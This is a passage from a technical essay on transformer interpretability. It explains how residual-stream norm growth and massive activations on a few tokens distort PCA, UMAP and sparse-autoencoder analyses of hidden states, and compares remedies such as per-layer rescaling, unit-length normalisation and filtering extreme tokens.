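\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{L} v_k\Big\rVert^2\Big] = \sum_{k=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert v_k\rVert^2\big] = L ,
$$

and the norm is about $\sqrt L$. The next layer would need to write a vector of about that length to overwrite the state. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, add that the norm grows faster when the additions point partly along the state, as they tend to early in training. Only additions that consistently point against the state could prevent growth.

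This explains why the norm grows, but not why it grows by a constant percentage per layer in GPT-2 XL. If every sublayer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the state, the norm, ignoring the starting vector, would be $\sqrt{10}$ after 5 layers and $\sqrt{82}$ after 41. That is 2.9 times as large, but the growth per layer would fall from about 10 percent to about 1 percent. If all the additions pointed in the same direction, the norm would grow in proportion to depth, and the percentage would still fall. For the percentage to stay constant, later sublayers must write longer vectors.

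*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* derives exponential growth from weakly correlated additions, but only for a network without normalisation. In such a network, a longer state produces a longer output, so each addition is a fixed fraction of the total. With pre-norm, the output no longer scales with the length of the state, so the increase has to come from the weights and gains.

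The additions in GPT-2 XL can't be unrelated to the state either. If a block's update has relative length $\rho$ and cosine $c$ with the incoming state, the norm grows by the factor

$$
g = \sqrt{1+2\rho c+\rho^2}.
$$

For $g = 1.045$, an update at right angles to the state would have to be 30 percent as long as the state. An update 10 percent as long would need a cosine of about 0.41 with the state. The 2023 measurements showed that assuming the outputs were uncorrelated with the state predicted far too little growth, so the outputs must point partly in the state's direction.

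Training usually discourages longer outputs, because weight decay penalises large weights. Csordás and colleagues give this as a reason why the outputs of late layers don't grow as fast as the residual stream. Franke and colleagues suspect that the gains, which are often exempt from weight decay, produce much of the increase in length. *LayerRoPE* (2026) offers some support. It finds that the gains in 16 language models change systematically with depth, and that about 99 percent of their coordinates follow a shared pattern across layers.

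It is still unclear whether the growth benefits the model. Figliolia and Millidge built transformers in which a layer's influence does not depend on the norm, and these trained better than standard ones, especially when they were deep. The standard models reached norms up to 120 times as large. But the method proposed in *LayerRoPE* lets a model learn how strongly to scale what its sublayers read and write at each depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, the learned scaling raised the variance of the stream to between 4 and 100 times that of the underlying model, which is hard to explain if growth is only a defect.

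### What growth does to a pooled PCA

Growth of 4.5 percent per layer multiplies the norm by $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$ over 36 layers, and the variance by about 24. Suppose layers 5 and 41 hold the same arrangement of tokens, except that layer 41's is 4.9 times as large. If an analyst pools the two layers, layer 41 supplies $24/25$, or about 96 percent, of the variance within layers. Differences between tokens that appear only at layer 5 are therefore very unlikely to affect the axes.

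Pooling all 37 layers from 5 to 41 spreads the effect over many layers. Under the same assumption, the last ten layers account for about 61 percent of the within-layer variance and the first ten for about 6 percent.

The pooled covariance also contains differences between the layers' means. With the same number of tokens from each of $L$ layers, it is

$$
C = \frac1L\sum_{\ell} C_\ell + \frac1L\sum_{\ell}(m_\ell-\bar m)(m_\ell-\bar m)^{\top},
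$$

where $C_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the covariance and mean at layer $\ell$ and $\bar m$ is the overall mean. Growth adds to the second term as well, because it moves the mean of each layer further from the origin.

If the tokens at layer 5 in the two-layer example have variance 1 in every direction and a mean $\mu$ with squared length 10, the average within-layer variance is $(1+23.8)/2 = 12.4$ in every direction. The difference between the two means, $\mu$ and $4.9\mu$, adds about 38 to the variance along $\mu$ and nothing in other directions. PC1 therefore points along $\mu$, with a variance of about 50. The plot shows two clouds along this axis, the later one further out and 4.9 times as wide. Only the scale has changed, but the network appears to have moved the tokens and spread them out. Dividing each layer by its average norm would make the clouds coincide exactly.

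This growth makes a common kind of plot hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues ran questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark through three Llama models and took the raw state of the last token at every layer. They applied centred PCA to the states from all layers together, without removing the growth. The points formed smooth curves in order of depth and spread outward towards the later layers. They interpret this as a sign that transformers build their representations in a linear, compositional way. But the norm growth they report would push the points outward even if their directions stayed the same. The curved path shows that directions also change, but not by how much.

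The paper's evidence that the method is stable has the same weakness. Removing the question mark from 450 prompts changed cosine similarities a great deal, but positions along PC1 still correlated above 0.98 with the originals. An axis that mainly tracks vector length could produce this correlation even if it held little information about the prompts.

The paper also describes its data in two incompatible ways. In one passage, each row of the matrix is one prompt at one layer. In another, each row joins a prompt's states from all layers into one long vector. The second layout gives one point per prompt, not a path, so the plotted curves presumably come from the first. Growth in vector length would bias the second layout as well, because the coordinates from late layers would have the largest variances.

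### Plots by layer at unit length

Ning and colleagues removed the growth by dividing every state by its own length before PCA. They ran 128 passages of 1024 tokens through GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2048 tokens through LLaMa-7B, all from PG-19, a collection of books written before 1919. Except at the first position, the average norm rose gradually with depth in both models and then jumped in the last block. They report that when they plotted raw states from all layers together, the long vectors from late layers dominated the plot and made it uninteresting.

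They fitted PCA to all states except those at the first position, but plotted only averages because millions of points would have been unreadable. They averaged either over passages, which left one point for each layer and sequence position, or over positions, which left one point for each layer and passage. In both kinds of plot and in both models, the layers appeared in order of depth. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector, and these vectors produced a wavy curve at every layer in the plot averaged over passages. LLaMa-7B has no such vectors, and its pattern was less clear.

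Length can't explain the order of the layers here, so this order is better evidence of changing directions than the outward spread in a raw plot. But we would expect much the same order from addition alone. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the cosine between the states after $j$ and $k$ layers, with $j<k$, is about $\sqrt{j/k}$. This is 0.95 for layers 10 and 11 but only 0.5 for layers 10 and 40, and that difference is enough to put the layers in order.

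To save memory, the team first used PCA to reduce the LLaMa states from 4096 to 512 dimensions, which affects how far one can trust the plots. If they fitted this PCA to raw states from all depths together, late layers had more influence on which directions were kept. The effect is probably small with 512 dimensions, and the paper describes the impact of the reduction as minimal.

It is also unclear which GPT-2 model the paper used. The paper names GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks, while GPT-2 Small has 12. The published blog version by Ning and colleagues repeats both statements. This affects how to read several other plots, which use blocks 2 to 8 as "intermediate" blocks. Those blocks are in the middle of GPT-2 Small but would all lie in the first quarter of GPT-2 Large.

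### Three ways to remove the growth

Ning and colleagues divide each state by its own length, which gives every layer the same total squared length. Because their PCA is uncentred, every layer then has the same weight. In centred PCA, layers of equal norm can have different weights because their states can vary by different amounts. Suppose the states at two layers both have a root mean square norm of 10. At the first layer, the mean has length 9.95 and the spread around it is 1. At the second, the mean has length 8 and the spread is 6, so this layer supplies 36 times as much within-layer variance. For centred PCA it may be better to subtract each layer's mean and divide by the spread, though that also removes the path of the mean through the layers.

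Scaling vectors to unit length also shares two drawbacks with using normalised states. It removes the differences in norm between tokens at the same layer, and the arrow between two successive points no longer shows what the sublayer added.

Using one scale factor per layer avoids most of this damage. Let $s_\ell$ be the root mean square norm at layer $\ell$, computed without the first position, and plot $h^\ell/s_\ell$. Tokens at the same layer keep their relative lengths, and anyone who has the list of factors can undo the rescaling. The change across a block also remains a simple sum,

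$$
\frac{h^{\ell}}{s_\ell} = \frac{s_{\ell-1}}{s_\ell}\cdot\frac{h^{\ell-1}}{s_{\ell-1}} + \frac{u^{\ell}}{s_\ell},
$$

where $u^\ell$ is the block's update. The first term shows that every old state moves towards the origin as the norm grows. With growth of 4.5 percent, a token to which the block added nothing would still move inward by about 4 percent.

When all tokens at a layer have nearly the same norm, the two methods give nearly the same plot. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports norms this tightly concentrated in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. It attributes this partly to normalisation constraining the norm of the stream, but that explanation does not hold for pre-norm blocks. Gupta and colleagues found that the spread of norms differed widely between models, so the spread is worth checking in each one.

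Both forms of rescaling make it harder to see what happens to early outputs. As the stream grows, an early layer's output makes up a smaller share of it, which the developers of the Kimi models call dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Suppose a sublayer at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL adds a vector of length 1 to a state of length 10, and no later sublayer changes that contribution. In a plot of raw states, it still has length 1 at layer 41. In a rescaled plot, it has shrunk to about a fifth of its original size. The rescaled plot shows the right share, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the contribution was diluted or erased, because it would have shrunk by the same amount if the stream had not grown and a later sublayer had erased four fifths of it.

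The share matters to the next sublayer because that sublayer reads a normalised copy, so the shrinking is not just an artefact of the plot. But a small share can still matter. In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, each layer could read only what a window of the most recent layers had added. The loss was almost 9 with the narrowest window and approached the normal 3.14 as the window widened, improving most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. The widest windows are a weak test because they change nothing for the early layers. An analyst can compute Janiak and colleagues' ratio from the raw states to find out whether an old output has been diluted or erased.

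The remaining option is to fit a separate PCA at each layer. No layer can then dominate another, and each plot shows the directions that matter most at its own depth. Dhor and Chen give some reason to think layers differ enough to justify this. They fitted a model that predicts a token's next state from its current one, separately for each layer and once for all layers. On held-out data in GPT-2 Small, the relative error was 0.433 for the pooled fit and 0.263 for the separate fits. The corresponding errors were 0.417 and 0.326 in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.291 and 0.244 in Qwen3-8B-Base. They tested prediction rather than PCA, but the results do show that a single description of all depths loses some accuracy.

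Fitting PCA separately at each layer makes it impossible to draw a path across layers. PC1 at layer 10 and PC1 at layer 11 may be different directions, and even when they are the same, PCA can return one with its sign reversed, which flips the plot. Rotating each plot to match its neighbour makes the plots easier to compare but can also hide a real rotation of the states.

For a path through the layers, one scale factor per layer is usually best, with the factors shown in a small plot alongside. Unit length is better when only directions matter or when a few very long states would otherwise dominate the projection. A separate fit for each layer is better for studying how tokens are arranged at each depth. Raw lengths belong in a pooled plot only if the analyst wants to show the absolute size of the additions.

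### A false jump at the last layer

Some apparent changes at the end of a path come from the software. For GPT-2 and Llama models, Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list of hidden states containing the embeddings and the raw state after each block except the last. For the last block, it returns only the state after the model's final normalisation. TransformerLens stores the raw state after every block, including the last, and keeps the final normalised state under a separate name.

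Suppose the raw norms after the last three blocks of a Llama model with 4096 coordinates are 100, 110 and 200. RMSNorm without gain rescales the last state to length 64, so the norms in the list are 100, 110 and roughly 64, depending on the gain. In a pooled PCA plot, the path appears to turn back towards the origin where the raw norm increases most. Ning and colleagues measured the two steps separately and found that the norm rises sharply in the last block, then drops after the final normalisation.

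The mistake also gives a wrong value for the last block's update if the analyst computes it by subtracting successive entries. Scaling the vectors to unit length removes the false change in length but not the change in direction that the final gain causes. The analyst can check for the mistake by multiplying the last entry by the unembedding matrix. If this reproduces the model's scores without further normalisation, the entry is already normalised, and the analyst should record the last block's output directly.

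## What a few tokens with extreme activations do to each view

Scaling each layer by its average norm removes the growth between layers, but token states within a layer can also differ in norm. Massive activations at a few positions can give a token's raw state a norm hundreds of times as large as its neighbours'. In a plot of raw states, the first axis may then mostly separate those tokens from the rest.

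McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, quote the usual definition, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024. An activation is massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1000 times the median absolute value in its layer. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so these thresholds miss it there. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed shared none of their three most extreme coordinates, and the affected position also varied. Within a trained model, the same three coordinates were the most extreme in ten unrelated passages. An analyst can therefore identify them once per model but can't reuse the list for another model.

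The affected token is usually the first in the text, whichever token that is. Ning and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B each token in its vocabulary as a one-token text, and the great majority produced states with very large norms in the middle layers. The effect does not require the special marker that normally opens a text for this model.

### Why one long vector takes the first axis

A single long vector is enough to force a dominant direction, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove. Let $M$ be the squared length of the long state $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states $x_i$. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, define the alignment

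$$
\alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i ,
$$

which is 0 when the other states are all at right angles to $x_0$ and 1 when they all lie along it. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix of states then satisfies

$$
\sigma_1^2\;\ge\; M+\alpha R,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R}\;\ge\;\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.
$$

The quantity $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections onto any one direction. Projecting onto the direction of $x_0$ gives $M$ from the long state and $\alpha R$ from the others, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

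In a text of 128 tokens where one state has length 1000 and the other 127 have length 1, $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 127. Even if $\alpha$ is 0, the top direction holds at least 1,000,000/1,000,127 of the total squared length, which is more than 99.98 percent. If all 128 states had length 1, this lower bound would be only 1/128, or about 0.8 percent.

The theorem is about uncentred data, but subtracting the mean barely helps. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the tokens form a group whose mean lies at distance $D$ from the mean of the rest, and let $V$ be the average variance within the two groups, summed over all directions. The gap between the groups adds $f(1-f)D^2$ to the variance along the line that joins them, so

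$$
\text{share of PC1}\;\ge\;\frac{f(1-f)D^2}{f(1-f)D^2+V}.
$$

In the example, $f$ is 1/128 and $D$ is about 1000, so the numerator is about 7,750. Since $V$ is at most 1, the bound is again above 99.98 percent. The bound falls to zero if the sample contains no extreme tokens or only extreme tokens, because centring then removes whatever the tokens share.

### Where the long vectors enter the stream

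Shi and colleagues traced the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to the MLP of a single layer, after which the residual stream carried them forward. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested a similar account in Llama 3 8B by removing only the first layer's MLP output at the first position. The first token's state then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to about a hundred times their length. The share of attention heads that directed at least 30 percent of their attention to that token fell from 85–100 percent to zero.

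They also measured the entropy of the squared singular values, which is near zero when one direction holds almost everything. It stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 after the removal, but normally fell to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits in its text but calls the quantity normalised entropy in its figures. If the values are in bits, an entropy of 0.5 would still leave at least 89 percent of the squared length along one direction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the intervention eliminates the effect. The claim makes sense if the values are normalised.

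Some models have more than one source. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove all of those stages to eliminate the effect. Baroni and colleagues located the jump in GPT-2 Medium at an attention sublayer, so the source is not always an MLP.

Extreme activations should cause fewer problems for an analyst who plots sublayer outputs. They should appear in the outputs of the few sublayers that write them, and again near the end of the network, where one or more blocks cancel them. In between, the raw state still contains the extreme values but the sublayer outputs do not. This is inferred from how sublayer outputs add up in the residual stream, not from PCA on those outputs. The analyst should still check the lengths of the outputs, because even an addition a hundredth the size of a massive activation could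 be long compared with ordinary outputs.

### How much variance the first axis can absorb

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect on PCA in ten models. They ran Wikipedia text through each model, recorded the raw states after a middle block and applied centred PCA to all positions together. PC1 held about 70 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and more than 90 percent in most of the others.

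Measured at every depth of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 5 percent of the variance in the embeddings, 59 percent after block 2 and 93 percent after block 3. Its share stayed close to that level for several blocks, then fell, and was 64 percent after the last block. In three copies of the network with random weights, PC1 held only 4 to 5 percent of the variance after every block. The dominant direction therefore comes from training rather than from the text or the architecture.

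The model's final normalisation reduced PC1's share from 64 percent to 6, close to the 4 percent in the untrained networks. Plots of the raw and normalised states would therefore look very different, even for the same tokens at the same depth. Dividing by length may not explain the whole drop, because the final LayerNorm also applies a gain and a bias. PC1's share at the last layer also varies between models. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share was 93 percent in the middle of the network but only 11 percent after the last block, before any normalisation.

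When PC1 dominates, the percentages of variance usually shown on a plot are misleading. After block 4 of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 93.3 percent of the variance and PC2 holds 0.7 percent, so a caption could correctly say that the two axes capture 94 percent. But if PC1 mainly separates the extreme tokens from the rest, only PC2 is left to show how the other tokens differ, and it captures about 11 percent of the variance outside PC1.

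Delisle and Tan found the same problem in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that rebuild a state from a small number of learned directions called features. Researchers often judge an SAE by the share of variance it fails to explain. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$
\text{unexplained share outside PC1}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1-w_1}.
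$$

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

The features also differed between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model from different random starts and ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the five most affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each SAE reconstructed PC1 from a different set of directions. When they removed PC1 before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–40 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

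The dominant direction is only one cause, because a penalty on large feature values raised the share in GPT-2 from 6 to 95 percent with PC1 still in the data. PCA avoids this problem because it finds the same PC1 every time. With both PCA and SAEs, though, high explained variance can hide a poor fit to ordinary tokens.

### Text length changes the result

The formula with $f$ implies that PC1's share depends on the length of the analyst's texts. If each text contains a fixed number of extreme tokens, longer texts dilute them. We can test this with Delisle and Tan's measurements on the middle layer of Pythia-160M. PC1 accounted for 88 percent of the variance when the text was cut into chunks of 128 tokens, 67 percent with chunks of 512 tokens, and 33 percent with contexts of 2049 tokens, which joined several texts together.

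If we start from the 88 percent and assume that only the fraction of extreme tokens changes, the formula predicts about 64 percent for 512 tokens and 31 percent for 2049, both close to the measured values. Two analysts studying the same layer of the same model could therefore report very different values for PC1 because one used longer passages.

### Leaving tokens out

Ning and colleagues usually drop the first position before fitting PCA. Delisle and Tan's results show that this works in some models and fails in others. The table gives the percentage of middle-layer variance that PC1 explained on passages of up to 128 tokens, with PCA refitted after each exclusion.

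| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker | 98 | 91 | 91 |
| Pythia-160M | 92 | 88 | 88 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77 | 67 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no opening marker | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, dropping one position per passage removes almost the whole effect. For Llama, this depends on the marker that its tokeniser normally adds at the start of a text. Without the marker, PC1 still explains 91 percent of the variance after the first position is dropped, probably because later tokens also become extreme. Turning the marker off to get cleaner data would therefore make the problem harder to fix.

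The other models have extreme tokens elsewhere in the text. By Delisle and Tan's length cutoffs, 1.4 percent of tokens in GPT-2 were extreme, compared with 1.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9 percent in Pythia-1.4B. If GPT-2 has one such token per passage, Pythia-1.4B has about two.

In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position did little, but dropping special tokens as well cut PC1's share of the variance from 67 to 15 percent. In a run with passages of up to 512 tokens, dropping the first position changed nothing. This suggests that padding in front of the passages moved the opening marker away from the start of the array. It is safer to identify the extreme tokens by what they are, or by the length of their activation vectors, than by their index.

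Filtering by length doesn't require knowing where the extreme tokens are. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed all states longer than a multiple of the median length. After layer 7, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens, and PC1's share fell from 99.7 to 3 percent. After layer 18, it fell from 99.1 to 2.5 percent.

The cutoff matters more in late layers. After layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 times the median length reduced PC1's share of the variance from 75 to 8 percent, but a cutoff of 20 times removed almost nothing and left the share at 75 percent. One reason may be that ordinary states grow with depth, so the extreme ones are a smaller multiple of the median. A histogram of lengths at each layer would show the gap between ordinary and extreme states and where to put the cutoff.

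### Keeping the tokens and changing the vectors

If the extreme tokens have to stay in the plot, for example because the analyst wants to follow every position, one remedy is to normalise the states to unit length, so that no two can be more than 2 apart. If a fraction $f$ of the tokens is extreme, the gap between their mean and the mean of the other tokens then adds at most $4f(1-f)$ to the variance. For one token in 128, this is about 0.03, while the total variance can be as high as 1.

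Even after normalisation, the extreme tokens can still determine PC1, because they form a tight cluster. Suppose the ordinary states have an average cosine of 0.81 with each other, and the extreme ones are at right angles to the ordinary states' mean. At unit length, the ordinary states then have a variance of only 0.19, and one extreme token in 128 accounts for about 7 percent of the total variance. That could be enough to determine PC1 if no direction among the ordinary tokens accounts for as much.

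The other remedy is to subtract each state's component along PC1. In Pythia-160M, this raised the share of top SAE features with a match in another run from 4 to 86 percent. Removing up to 50 directions did not consistently improve on that, so one direction seems to account for most of the problem there. In a PCA plot, removing PC1 makes the old second and third components the new first and second, so the analyst could fit PCA once and plot PC2 against PC3.

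Removing PC1 also discards the ordinary tokens' variation along it. Suppose ordinary states vary along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ with variance 1, and one extreme token aligns PC1 with the first coordinate axis. Removing PC1 leaves only the second coordinate, where the ordinary states have variance 0.36. Dropping the extreme token and refitting PCA would recover the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ with its full variance.

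Delisle and Tan compared several of these remedies for training SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B. On tokens with ordinary activation norms, the standard SAE left 28 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Removing PC1 before training lowered this to 24 percent, while filtering out high-norm tokens raised it to 34 percent. In GPT-2 the two remedies gave nearly identical results. These figures measure how well an SAE reconstructs states, so they don't show which remedy makes the better plot.

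For a plot of ordinary tokens, the best default is to filter out tokens with extreme vector lengths at each layer. This leaves the remaining vectors unchanged and puts no constraint on PCA's axes, and the analyst can state how many tokens were removed and where they were. Scaling every vector to unit length is better if the extreme tokens must be visible. UMAP can avoid the problem with cosine distance, which ignores vector length, though Ning and colleagues still saw scattered outliers in some of their LLaMa layouts that length can't explain.

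### Whether the hidden direction matters

Leaving PC1 out of a plot might hide something important if the model needs the information PC1 carries. Delisle and Tan tested whether it does by editing the middle-layer states as the model ran. In one experiment they set every token's PC1 coordinate to the average over all tokens. In another they set it to the average for the token's position in the text, so first tokens kept a typical first-token value. The table gives the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

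| Model | No edit | PC1 set to overall mean | PC1 set to mean for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

The models depend on this direction. Setting the coordinate along it to the overall mean made GPT-2's and Llama's predictions much worse and Qwen's almost useless. The same edit along random directions changed the loss by only about 0.01.

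The last column is more useful for deciding what to plot. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing PC1 with its average for the position works as well as keeping the true value. PC1 therefore matters in those models almost entirely because it marks whether a token comes first. The analyst already knows which token is first, so a plot can leave out that axis without losing useful information. In Qwen, using the position average still raises the loss by 1.9, so PC1 also depends on the text. Most likely, the text determines which later tokens become extreme, and averaging by position blurs this. An analyst who filters these tokens out of a Qwen plot should therefore list them.

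PC1 carries little information about the content of the text in either case. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's PC1 coordinate explained 5 percent of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token and 0.2 percent of the variation in how common the current token is. The rest of the state explained 74 and 93 percent, respectively. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, topic or emotion from averaged states. Removing PC1 changed their average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model tested, and classifiers given only PC1 did little better than guessing.

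Removing PC1 does discard some information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full state explained 55 percent of the variation in how surprising the next token was, but only 19 percent without PC1. This drop may be another effect of the first position, since a model can hardly predict how a text begins. In several models, removing PC1 also made a token's position harder to recover, most in Gemma-2-9B, where the explained variation fell from 97 to 68 percent.

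Delisle and Tan also tested where the models need the PC1 direction by removing its component from the output of individual MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it from the MLP in layer 1 (counting from zero) raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the original PC1 coordinate at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82, so its absence had already disrupted the computation in the layers in between. Removing the component from the MLP in layer 10 had no effect. In GPT-2, removing it from either of the two MLPs that contributed most to it did no harm, which fits the view that the long vectors there do not come from a single MLP.

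### A claim that lengths barely vary

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* seems to contradict the claim that PC1 holds 97 percent of the variance because of a few extreme tokens. It reports that the lengths of token states within a layer are tightly concentrated, and argues that the states differ mainly in direction. If that held for every token, extreme tokens could not add much variance.

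Delisle and Tan pooled all positions in each passage, including the first, whereas the other study measured geometry only at the last token of each prompt. A sample of last tokens contains no first tokens (unless a prompt is one token long), so $f$ is zero for any model whose extreme tokens all occur at the first position.

The paper's own figures allow a rough check. After removing the direction of the predicted token, it gives the participation ratio of the leading directions of variance. If the directions hold shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of the variance, this ratio is

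$$
\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}\;\le\;\frac1{p_1^2},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1\le\frac1{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}.
$$

In Llama 8B the ratio averaged 4.0 over five depths, so the largest of those directions held at most about half of the variance at a typical depth. Delisle and Tan found that the largest direction in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B held 97 percent of the variance when they pooled all positions, and 3 percent when they dropped the first position. The choice of token positions explains this difference well. The studies by Fernando and Guitchounts and by Liu and colleagues used last tokens, so they were less exposed to this problem, but they were no less exposed to growth between layers.

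But sampling cannot fully explain this, because vector length can dominate even when every state comes from the last position. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B IT to classify 85 statements, such as paradoxes and contradictions, and took the raw state of the last prompt token. After layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2 percent of the variance, and its correlation with vector length was 0.99995.

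Lee then divided every state by its own length and ran PCA again. PC1's share fell to 26.1 percent, so the original PC1 had mostly measured length. Lee does not explain why the lengths varied so much. Every prompt used the same template, so the same wording probably preceded each last token, and perhaps the last token's activations sometimes become extreme in this model. The claim about concentrated lengths is based on other models, including Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. It may hold for last tokens in those models but not elsewhere.

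Lee's two steps are a quick check for any PCA plot of raw states. The analyst first correlates the PC1 coordinates with the vector lengths, then rescales the vectors to unit length, repeats PCA and compares PC1's share of the variance. If the correlation is close to 1 or −1 and the share drops a lot, the axis mostly reflects length.

The correlation alone can mislead, because one token of length 1000 among 127 of length 1 will produce a correlation near 1 whatever the other tokens do. The analyst should therefore recompute it without the longest tokens. If it drops sharply, a few extreme states were responsible and filtering will help. If it stays high, length varies across the whole sample, and unit-length states are the better choice. The states can also contain information that a length-dominated axis doesn't show. In Lee's plots, the four types of statement never formed separate clusters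 in the first two components, but a linear classifier on the states after layer 18 could tell coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

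## Whether attention and MLP outputs occupy different regions

When Ning and colleagues plotted attention and MLP outputs together, the two occupied separate regions in both GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, with both PCA and UMAP. They present this as their main finding and know of no earlier report of it.

The separation between attention and MLP outputs matters for the choice of signal only if the two vary along different directions, not if they differ only by a constant vector.

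### The plots and the repeated runs

The team used only the outputs of blocks it calls intermediate (2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMa-7B) and left out the first token. As in its plots by layer, it used LLaMa vectors already reduced to 512 dimensions, fitted uncentred PCA to the individual vectors and plotted averages over passages. Each point here represents one sublayer at one sequence position. The separation appeared with and without scaling the vectors to unit length, so a difference in length can't explain it.

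Averaging makes clusters look tighter than they are. The mean of 128 independent vectors has a standard deviation about 11 times smaller than that of a single vector. Two clouds whose centres are one standard deviation apart overlap heavily, but after averaging, the same distance would be about 11 standard deviations.

The UMAP plots avoid this problem because they show individual outputs. The team fitted UMAP, with cosine distance, to 100,000 randomly chosen outputs, then used the fitted projection to place 500,000 others. Attention and MLP outputs separated again.

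UMAP is partly random, so the team reran it after a reviewer asked about its stability. The separation between attention and MLP outputs appeared every time. The GPT-2 layouts hardly changed between runs, but in three of the six LLaMa runs shown in the paper, a few distant outliers squeezed all the other points into a small area.

Cosine distance ignores length, so long vectors can't explain the outliers. Vectors close to zero could, since their direction is nearly arbitrary, but the shortest output had length 0.87 and the median was 5.73. In one layout, the team searched 15 of the 64 passages for the outliers and found them in two. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 outputs, from the MLP of block 20 at a full stop. The other had 137, all from the attention sublayer of block 19 and nearly all at a vertical bar. UMAP placed the outliers from both passages in almost the same spot,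 although the cosine between the full stop's output and one of the others was only about 0.08, so points that are close together in a UMAP plot may not be similar.

Fitting UMAP to 500,000 outputs produced extreme outliers almost every time. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few of the 5.8 million outputs might cause these outliers whenever the fitting sample includes one of them. This is consistent with how often the outliers appeared. If there were 40 such outputs, a sample of 100,000 would contain at least one about half the time, and a sample of 500,000 about 97 percent of the time. The outliers do not affect the main result, because attention and MLP outputs stayed apart within the main cluster.

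### How a constant offset could produce the separation

Suppose every attention output is $(3, 0, t)$ and every MLP output is $(0, 3, t)$, where $t$ is 1 for some tokens and −1 for others. Both kinds of output vary only along the third axis, and in the same way. Yet the cosine between two attention outputs is at least 0.8, while the cosine between an attention output and an MLP output is at most 0.1. UMAP with cosine distance would therefore separate the two kinds.

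Uncentred PCA would also separate the attention outputs from the MLP outputs. The mean square is 4.5 along each of the first two axes and 1 along the third, so the plot shows the first two. All attention outputs fall on one point and all MLP outputs on another, so the plot doesn't show the variation between tokens.

Ordinary centring does not solve this. If the two components have the same covariance $C$, means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_m$, and equal numbers of outputs, the matrices that PCA decomposes are

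$$
\begin{aligned}
M_{\text{uncentred}} &= C+\tfrac12\left(\mu_a\mu_a^{\top}+\mu_m\mu_m^{\top}\right),\\
M_{\text{centred}} &= C+\tfrac14(\mu_a-\mu_m)(\mu_a-\mu_m)^{\top}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting one overall mean from the attention and MLP outputs removes what their two means share but keeps the gap between them. Removing the gap requires subtracting each component's own mean.

A sublayer that adds the same vector to every token shifts all the points without changing their arrangement, and centred PCA at that depth removes the shift. An offset of this kind is therefore not a reason to avoid plotting the residual stream. The stream would mix two distinct patterns only if attention and MLP outputs varied differently from token to token.

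### Three checks and the evidence so far

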